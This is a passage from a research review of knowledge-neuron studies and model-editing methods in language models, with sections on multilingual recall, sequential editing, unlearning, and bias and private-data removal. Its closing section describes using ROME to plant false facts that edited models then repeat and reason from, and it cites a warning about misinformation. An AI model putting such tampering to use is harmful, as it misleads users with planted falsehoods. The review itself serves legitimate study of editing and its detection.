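Later work only partly supports the idea that the shared neurons sit in the last layers. The strongest support comes from the same group. In *One Mind, Many Tongues*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied seven languages and four models, favouring neurons whose scores were high and stable across paraphrases and languages. They again found the largest share in the last few layers. Erasing these neurons in LLaMA3-8b succeeded for an average of 68.2% of facts across the languages, compared with 40.9% for random neurons. But specificity was only 10.1%, meaning that about nine in ten answers to unrelated questions also changed. The researchers attributed this to the large number of neurons they had to edit. Because erasure did so much general damage, the test is weak evidence that the neurons belong to particular facts.

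Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons*, used a simpler criterion. They counted how often each neuron was active while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B processed the same facts in English and Chinese, and kept the neurons that were often active in both languages. These shared neurons were most numerous in the middle layers and the last layer. Like the activation baseline in the 2021 work, this criterion has the weakness that it does not measure whether a neuron affects the answer.

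The difference between the two locations is clearer in their editing results. For each fact, they searched for a change to the shared neurons' activations that would produce the new answer in both languages. They stored this change in a cache and applied it whenever a question named the edited subject, without changing the model's weights. In Llama, their editing measures averaged 73.35 when they changed activations in layer 12 and 33.43 when they changed them in the last layer. They suspect that the last layer is too close to the output for one change to produce answers in different languages.

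The choice of neurons made little difference with the best combination of layers, where the shared neurons scored 74.91 and the same number of random ones scored 74.69. The method selected about two-thirds of the neurons in each layer, so a random selection would include many of the same ones. The method still scored 70.25 with only 5% of the neurons, but Zhang and colleagues did not report a score for random neurons at that size. Editing layer 0 scored 66.60, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where a fact is stored, as Hase and colleagues had found in English.

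Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence on recall in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*. They recorded a model's internal vector at the last token of an English prompt and inserted it while the model processed a prompt in another language. In the two GPT-style models they tested, the vector first carried the relation, such as "capital of", and only later the language of the answer. The model could apply a vector from an English prompt to a subject in another language. Fierro and colleagues conclude that models represent subjects and relations largely independently of language, but that extracting the answer depends on the language.

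This suggests that much of the sharing happens before the last layers, contrary to Chen and colleagues' explanation that models can encode language-independent facts only there. The late MLP layers still did much of the extraction in most languages in these two models. As in English, scoring neurons only where the answer appears would favour those in the late layers.

Models may also learn the same fact more than once. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed the model OLMo-7B through training and found that recall depended mainly on how often a fact appeared in the data, whatever the language. The model also learned some rare facts in other languages through transfer from English, especially facts involving names.

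Edits made in English often fail to carry over to other languages. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, tested AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT designed to leave existing associations unchanged. After English edits to Llama-3.1-8B, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 97.0% of cases in English and 89.6% in German, but only 58.7% in Hindi and 57.9% in Chinese.

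To find out why, they compared two changes to a layer's output. Let $r_1$ be the change that an English edit writes for the English prompt, and $r_2$ the change that an edit made directly in the other language would write. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the English change reaches the other language's key, the remaining gap is $r_2-\alpha r_1$. Splitting $r_2$ into a part $\gamma r_1$ along the English change and a part $r_2^\perp$ at right angles to it gives

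$$\frac{\lVert r_2-\alpha r_1\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2}=(\gamma-\alpha)^2+\frac{\lVert r_2^\perp\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2}$$

For ROME edits tested in Chinese, the average values at layer 20 were $\alpha=0.086$, $\gamma=0.297$ and $\lVert r_2^\perp\rVert/\lVert r_1\rVert=0.966$. The two terms are about 0.04 and 0.93, so almost all of the gap lies in directions that the English edit cannot supply. Extra training to make the languages' representations more alike raised $\alpha$ to 0.579 but left the perpendicular part at 0.960.

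Verma and colleagues caution that this does not rule out shared representations. The two changes come from separate searches for different answer words, so they could point in different directions even if the model retrieves the fact through shared steps.

### Grammar neurons and the knowledge neuron thesis

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Jingcheng Niu and three colleagues questioned whether these neurons hold knowledge. They challenged the knowledge neuron thesis, the claim that models recall facts from MLP weights that work like a key-value memory. They ran Dai and colleagues' search on grammar instead of facts. In "Carl cures those horses", for example, BERT has to choose "those" over "that". The search found the same neuron for 93% of the nouns they paired with "this" and 75% of those paired with "that", and a second neuron for all the nouns paired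 with "these" or "those".

Suppressing the plural neuron also made BERT less likely to use "both" and "several", which had not been used to find the neuron. But it had the same effect on "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but is more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues took this as a sign that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. By their measures, grammar was about as concentrated in a few neurons as facts were, and in the same top layers.

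Suppressing the grammar neurons reversed BERT's choice of word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues (2023), in which the efficacy of editing knowledge neurons ranged from 1.66% to 47.86%, depending on the model and dataset. Dai and colleagues' success rate of 34.4% in BERT falls within that range. The 5.2% figure is less damaging to the knowledge neurons account than it looks, because suppression does not insert a new answer. When Dai and colleagues suppressed neurons for facts, the correct answer also kept most of its probability.

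ROME did far better on the edited prompt, with at least 96% efficacy on the three relations Niu and colleagues tested, but its edits often failed on related statements. After an edit changed Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

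The synonym failure is the more telling of the two. Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that ROME works in only one direction, and "Rome is the capital of Italy" remains true after the edit. But "toothache" and "tooth pain" mean the same thing, so anyone correcting the model's medical advice would have to find and edit each phrase separately.

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. Their grammar experiments show that knowledge attribution is not specific to facts, but not that the neurons it finds for facts hold only word patterns, since the same layers could store both word patterns and knowledge. Failed edits do not settle the matter either, because a model that learned "toothache" and "tooth pain" from different texts could store the same advice in two places, and changing one would leave the other intact.

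The conclusion also depends on what counts as knowledge. Niu and colleagues expect knowledge to hold up under reversal and synonyms, and a few neurons could fail that standard even if the whole model met it. Their results establish more firmly that an edit can change a fact's wording in one place without changing the fact.

### Neurons that depend on the question

Chen's group accepted part of this criticism but kept the neuron as the unit of study. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) argue that many knowledge neurons belong to a particular question rather than to the fact behind it. They presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025.

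They found the neurons for each paraphrase of a fact separately, then calculated what share of all these neurons appeared for more than one paraphrase. If the share was below a threshold, they called the fact inconsistent. Three attribution methods, including the original one, agreed in classing 77% of facts as inconsistent in LLaMA3-8b and 42% in GPT-2.

These percentages depend on the threshold, but the overlap was small in every case. Even the consistent facts in LLaMA3-8b had an average overlap of only 0.16 with the original method. Dai and colleagues' filtering across paraphrases would have made this problem harder to see.

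Erasure gives better evidence because it tests the effect on other wordings. When the researchers erased the neurons for one question in LLaMA3-8b, generalization to paraphrases was 0.30 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones. Erasing the neurons for all the paraphrases raised generalization on the inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it also lowered specificity on those facts from 0.90 to 0.50 and raised perplexity on ordinary text by 105%.

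Chen and colleagues propose that attention selects the neurons used to answer a given question. When they suppressed the strongest attention links, the activations of that question's neurons and the probability of the answer fell, while the activations of random neurons and of neurons for other paraphrases changed little. This shows that the neurons depend on attention, but an MLP layer's input always includes what attention has gathered from the rest of the prompt. Suppressing the strongest links could have lowered the activations simply by removing information about the words the neurons respond to, without any separate selection step.

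The group's improved editing method complicates the claim that neurons belong to questions. It selects neurons whose scores are high on average across paraphrases and vary little between them. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, erasing these neurons gave generalization of 0.30 and specificity of 0.88, and raised perplexity by only 9%. The average of efficacy, generalization and specificity was 0.51, compared with 0.43 for erasing one question's neurons and 0.42 for erasing the neurons of all the paraphrases. So even these facts share some neurons across wordings, and the method finds them much as Dai and colleagues did, by looking for what the paraphrases have in common. Efficacy was still only 0.34, so most attempts to erase a fact failed even on the original question.

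## Neuron-level editing and its possible uses for safety, 2023–2026

ROME and MEMIT change a layer's whole second weight matrix. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, went back to changing a few neurons at a time because they had found that layer-based edits could also change a model's answers to other questions about the same subject. For example, after an edit that moved the next Olympic Games from Tokyo to Los Angeles, a model might answer "Los Angeles" to other questions about the Games. In another example, they changed the actress Jean Smart's occupation to cello teacher in LLaMA-2. Smart was born in Seattle, but the model placed her birth in the Czech Republic after the ROME edit and in Hungary after the MEMIT edit.

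CounterFact does not reveal this fault, because its specificity test changes the subject and keeps the relation. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, tested changes of subject and changes of relation separately in three newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. After MEMIT edits, the models rated the edited answer above the correct one for 70% to 75% of questions about the same subject but a different relation. They did so for 18% to 21% of questions with the same relation but a different subject, not far above the 10% to 16% before editing. Both ROME and MEMIT take their key from the subject's name, so different questions about the same subject produce similar keys.

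Part of the problem had a simpler cause, the learning rate used to find the new value. Most later methods had copied ROME's rate of 0.5. When Ye and colleagues lowered it to 0.01, MEMIT did better on all their measures than a version that other researchers had redesigned to fix the problem.

### FiNE

The method that Pan, Wang and colleagues proposed, FiNE (Fine-grained Neuron-level Knowledge Editing), scores each neuron by how much it adds directly to the model's score for the current answer:

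$$c_i=a_i\,(u_t\cdot v_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, $v_i$ is its value vector, and $u_t$ is the vector that the model uses to turn its final internal state into a score for token $t$. If the activation is 2 and the product $u_t\cdot v_i$ is 0.8, the neuron scores 1.6. Calculating this score takes one run of the model and no gradients, so it needs much less computation than knowledge attribution. But the score leaves out a neuron's effects through later layers, which knowledge attribution includes. That probably favours neurons near the output, and most of the neurons FiNE selected were in the higher layers. The researchers excluded the last few layers because edits there made the model's text much more repetitive.

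FiNE selects about 20 neurons per fact and uses gradient descent to learn a separate change to each one's value vector. This comes close to the fairer test of neuron-level editing that the ROME comparison lacked. On a set of false facts from the KnowEdit benchmark, the methods compared as follows in LLaMA-3-8B:

| Method | Efficacy | Correct when the subject has another name | Answers unchanged for other relations |
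|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23.1% | 23.1% | – |
| Knowledge neurons | 17.1% | 18.1% | 82.6% |
| ROME | 99.4% | 74.6% | 41.9% |
| MEMIT | 99.1% | 72.6% | 39.5% |
| FiNE | 100.0% | 89.6% | 90.5% |
| FiNE with random neurons | 100.0% | 79.0% | 84.1% |

The 82.6% for the knowledge neurons method means little, because a method that fails to insert the new answer will usually leave other answers unchanged too. In the last row, FiNE with randomly chosen neurons still left other relations unchanged about twice as often as ROME did, so most of its advantage on that measure seems to come from changing few weights, regardless of which ones. Choosing the right neurons mattered more when the subject was called by another name, and in GPT-J, where using random neurons lowered efficacy from 99.8% to 85.6%.

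The selected neurons may not be specific to individual facts, either. For the fact that the actress Pooja Hegde is an Indian citizen, the top neuron in GPT-J promoted the words "Delhi", "Gujarat" and "Mumbai", so it seems to relate to India in general.

### Thousands of successive edits

Anyone keeping a model up to date would have to edit it again and again. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Edit Less, Achieve More*, made 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, one after another, using question-and-answer facts from a dataset called ZsRE. Efficacy over all the edits made so far changed as follows:

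| Method | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | 14% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| ROME | 96% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| MEMIT | 98% | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| AlphaEdit | 99% | 99% | 93% | 32% |
| NMKE | 93% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

After 1,500 AlphaEdit edits, the damage extended well beyond the edited facts, and the model's scores on mathematics and coding tests had fallen to zero.

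NMKE, the researchers' own method, starts from AlphaEdit's update but applies it only to selected neurons. It scores each neuron by how much the answer's log probability rises when the neuron's contribution is amplified, then selects neurons that help on most prompts and neurons that help strongly on at least one. When the researchers instead scaled each neuron's update by its score, without leaving most neurons untouched, efficacy after 2,000 edits was 72% and specificity fell from 74% to 19%. Leaving most weights unchanged therefore matters a great deal, as it did for FiNE. Even so, NMKE's specificity was only 38% after 2,000 CounterFact edits.

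In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a way to keep whole-layer editing stable. MEMIT can make thousands of edits in one batch, but when it makes them one at a time, each update protects the original facts and doesn't account for earlier edits. In the worst case, the weights then grow in proportion to the number of edits. Methods that account for earlier edits, such as AlphaEdit, reduce this to logarithmic growth.

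Liu, Liu and colleagues showed that single edits can reproduce the batch result exactly. Giving old and new facts equal weight, let $A_j=C_0+\sum_{i\le j}k_ik_i^T$, and let $\Delta_j$ be MEMIT's change for the first $j$ facts. MEMIT's formula then says that $\Delta_jA_j=\sum_{i\le j}r_ik_i^T$, where $r_i=v_i-W_0k_i$. Adding a fact with key $k$, value $v$ and gap $r=v-W_0k$ gives

$$\Delta_{j+1}A_{j+1}=\Delta_jA_j+rk^T=\Delta_j(A_{j+1}-kk^T)+rk^T$$

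Multiplying by $A_{j+1}^{-1}$ and writing $W_j=W_0+\Delta_j$ leads to

$$W_{j+1}=W_j+(v-W_jk)\,k^TA_{j+1}^{-1}$$

If the keys and values come from the original model, each edit needs only the current weights and the running total $A$, and the size of the weights has a fixed upper limit. The match is exact for one layer, or for several layers with separate targets, but not for MEMIT's usual procedure, in which each layer's edit affects the next.

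With this method, efficacy in Qwen3-8B was still 91.3% after 10,000 single CounterFact edits. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 72.5% after 1,000 edits to 70.5% after 10,000. But specificity was 11.3% after the first 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000, so a model can evidently keep its general test scores while most of its answers to unrelated prompts change.

*ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026), by contrast, protects unrelated answers but often misses paraphrases. It gives each edit its own pair of vectors inside one MLP layer: an "address" that determines when the edit switches on, and a direction to write when it does. This adds one dedicated key-value entry per fact, which is close to what Dong and coauthors had hoped in 2021 to find already in the model. After 839 to 1,301 edits, efficacy was at least 95.5% and specificity at least 98.1% in three models, but generalization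 to paraphrases was only 22% to 47%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gate controlling each edit had an average value of 0.860 for the original request and 0.057 for a rewording.

Li and colleagues also found that collapse depends on the model. ROME lost almost all its efficacy on CounterFact in two Llama models but kept about 98% in Qwen3-8B, though its specificity there was 20% or less.

Another alternative is to edit features that are easier to interpret than raw neurons. In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used transcoders, separate networks that imitate an MLP layer with far fewer active units. They edited the transcoder features that contributed to the old answer and added the resulting difference to the model's internal state, without changing its weights. They report that models kept their general abilities after 3,000 edits. About half the selected features were active at the end of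 the prompt, and more than 75% were active either there or at the subject's last token. Causal tracing had identified roughly the same two positions.

### Neurons for a subject instead of a fact

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons tied to a person, place or other entity. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one person. Their prompts kept the name and varied the fact, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", whereas Dai and colleagues had varied the wording of one fact.

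They recorded each neuron's activation at the last token of the entity's name and calculated how many standard deviations it was from the neuron's average on 399 general prompts. The neuron's score for an entity is roughly $m^2/s$, where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of these values across prompts about that entity. A neuron therefore ranks highly if it is both unusually active and consistent. For 99% of 200 well-known entities in Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six of 28 layers. Dai and colleagues, who searched only at the blank, had found their neurons in much higher layers.

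Yona and colleagues tested whether the cells matter by multiplying their activations by a negative number. When they multiplied the Barack Obama cell's activation by −3, a measure of how well the model recalled facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed this kind of test. They take this as evidence that the cells are necessary for recall. But multiplying by −3 removes a neuron's contribution and also pushes the model's internal state in the opposite direction, so setting the activation to zero would be a better test of necessity.

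The opposite experiment is more convincing. The researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X an average entity's internal state, and activated one cell. They tested 109 questions that the model could answer with the name included. The right answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens for 63.3% of them, compared with 1.8% when the researchers activated another entity's cell. The 63.3% is somewhat inflated because they chose the best of nine activation strengths for each entity.

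The search mostly found the same neurons when Obama's name was misspelled or "Paris" was written in other languages, which suggests that these neurons respond to more than one spelling. But some different entities share a neuron: Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the search looked only at the end of the name, so these neurons may respond to the word instead of the entity. The evidence was weaker and less consistent in most of the other six models, although Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a further-trained version of the original model, kept nearly the same neurons.

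### Removing private data

*DEPN* (2023) extended the idea behind the 2021 erasing experiment to text that a model has memorised. It uses an attribution score to find "privacy neurons", which are associated with private information, and then edits them. The experiments used employee emails that a US regulator had made public while investigating the energy company Enron. The method reduced leaks without noticeably harming the model's performance, but erasure became less effective when a batch contained too many private items. The experiments covered only a few types of private information.

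That weakness matters because a real deletion request could involve many details about many people. Degenerate knowledge neurons, if models have them, would make deletion even harder. Information that a model no longer reveals may still be recoverable.

Suppressing an entity cell affects many facts about a person at once, which could make it a better target for removing personal data. But Yona and colleagues tested famous names and found their clearest results for popular entities. Most people who ask for their data to be removed are not famous, and a model may well have no such cell for them.

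### Reducing social bias

*Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (Pan, Raj and colleagues, 2026) used Dai and colleagues' attribution method directly. The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions such as "Do you think that race influences problem-solving skills?", where the expected answer is "No", and looked for neurons that raised the probability of the expected answers. Forty-five questions about race, gender and religion were enough to find them. Their method, KnowBias, strengthens these neurons, which are associated with recognising bias, by multiplying their activations by a constant whenever the model runs. It leaves the weights unchanged. The researchers avoided deleting neurons linked to biased answers because such neurons often serve other purposes.

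KnowBias had a better average rank on bias tests than seven other methods in each of the three models tested, two Llama models and one Qwen model with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On one part of StereoSet, a stereotype test in which 1 is the best score, Llama-3.2-3B's gender score improved from 0.70 to 0.86. Accuracy on four general reasoning tests changed by less than 4 percentage points in either direction. Some bias scores got worse, including the Qwen model's scores for race and religion on the same part of StereoSet.

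The choice of neurons clearly matters here, since random ones did much worse. What the chosen neurons represent is less clear. Neurons found with questions about race improved the gender score slightly more than those found with questions about gender (0.855 against 0.840). This fits the researchers' view that the neurons carry general knowledge about bias, but it would also fit a broader effect, such as making the model favor any one option less strongly.

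In one of the KnowBias paper's own examples, the method lowered the probability of a sentence about a man taking food to a homeless shelter from 84% to 50%, and raised that of a sentence about him looking for a car to steal from 11% to 50%. StereoSet counts this as an improvement because it treats equal preference for stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences as unbiased, but many people would say the change made the model worse.

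### Removing dangerous knowledge

Making a model unable to help with a subject such as biological weapons would mean removing a whole area of knowledge. An experiment by Liu, Sun and colleagues suggests that deleting a few neurons would not be enough. They looked for neurons specific to college biology in LLaMA2-7B and set the top 50 to zero. Accuracy on college biology questions fell only from 37.5% to 31.25%.

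Setting just ten neurons to zero cut the model's accuracy to 4.17%, but these neurons were active in chemistry as well as biology, and the model began to produce brackets and corrupted symbols. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model had lost the ability to answer at all. Liu, Sun and colleagues read these results as a sign that a small set of neurons holds the model's knowledge. The results seem to show instead that a few neurons are essential for producing sensible text, while knowledge of biology is spread more widely.

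Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) take a broader approach in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They analyse a trained model's internal mechanisms to decide which components to change. This can work on existing models, but it depends on finding the right components, and Hase and colleagues' results give reason for caution about whether such analysis can do so. *LACUNA* (2026) is a testbed for measuring how precisely unlearning methods find the right components.

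The alternative is to decide in advance where the knowledge will be stored. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) study ways to do this in *Beyond Data Filtering*. During training, text about a chosen subject mainly updates a designated set of weights, which the developer later deletes to remove a capability. The developer does not have to search for the knowledge, but must choose the subject and identify the relevant text before training, and cannot apply the method to a finished model. Some of the capability could survive if related knowledge also reaches the other weights.

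### Correcting facts and planting false ones

A correction is of limited use if the model does not apply it to anything else. FiNE raised LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy only from 21.7% to 22.4% on other questions whose answers should change as a result of an edit.

Ye and colleagues found that test results depend heavily on how researchers question the model. Most tests make the model complete a sentence immediately, whereas in a chat it can work through the steps. They used ROME to insert false facts into Qwen3.5-9B and asked questions that combined each one with another fact. Another language model scored the answers out of 100 for agreement with the inserted fact, and the average rose from 6.4 before editing to 65.8 after. About 57% of the answers after editing got full marks and 24% got zero. In 81% of the correct answers, the model stated the edited fact first and then reasoned from it.

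This is encouraging for corrections, but it also means that a planted falsehood can spread into fluent, reasoned answers. ROME inserts a false claim the same way it inserts a true one, and Meng and colleagues warned when they introduced it that people could use it to add misinformation or bias to a model.

However, an inserted fact may behave differently inside the model. *KnowledgeDebugger* gives an example in GPT-2 XL, where a ROME edit changed Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany. Before the edit, words associated with South Africa first appeared among the model's leading candidates at layer 39 of 48, but after it, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. If this were common, it might help people detect tampering, but one example is far too few to tell. A single edit can also badly damage a model. In another example from the same tool, placing China in Antarctica made the model's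 perplexity about 50 times higher.

None of these studies documents a developer using such edits in a deployed system. The recent experiments mostly used openly available models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and GPT-2 XL, from 2019, is even smaller.
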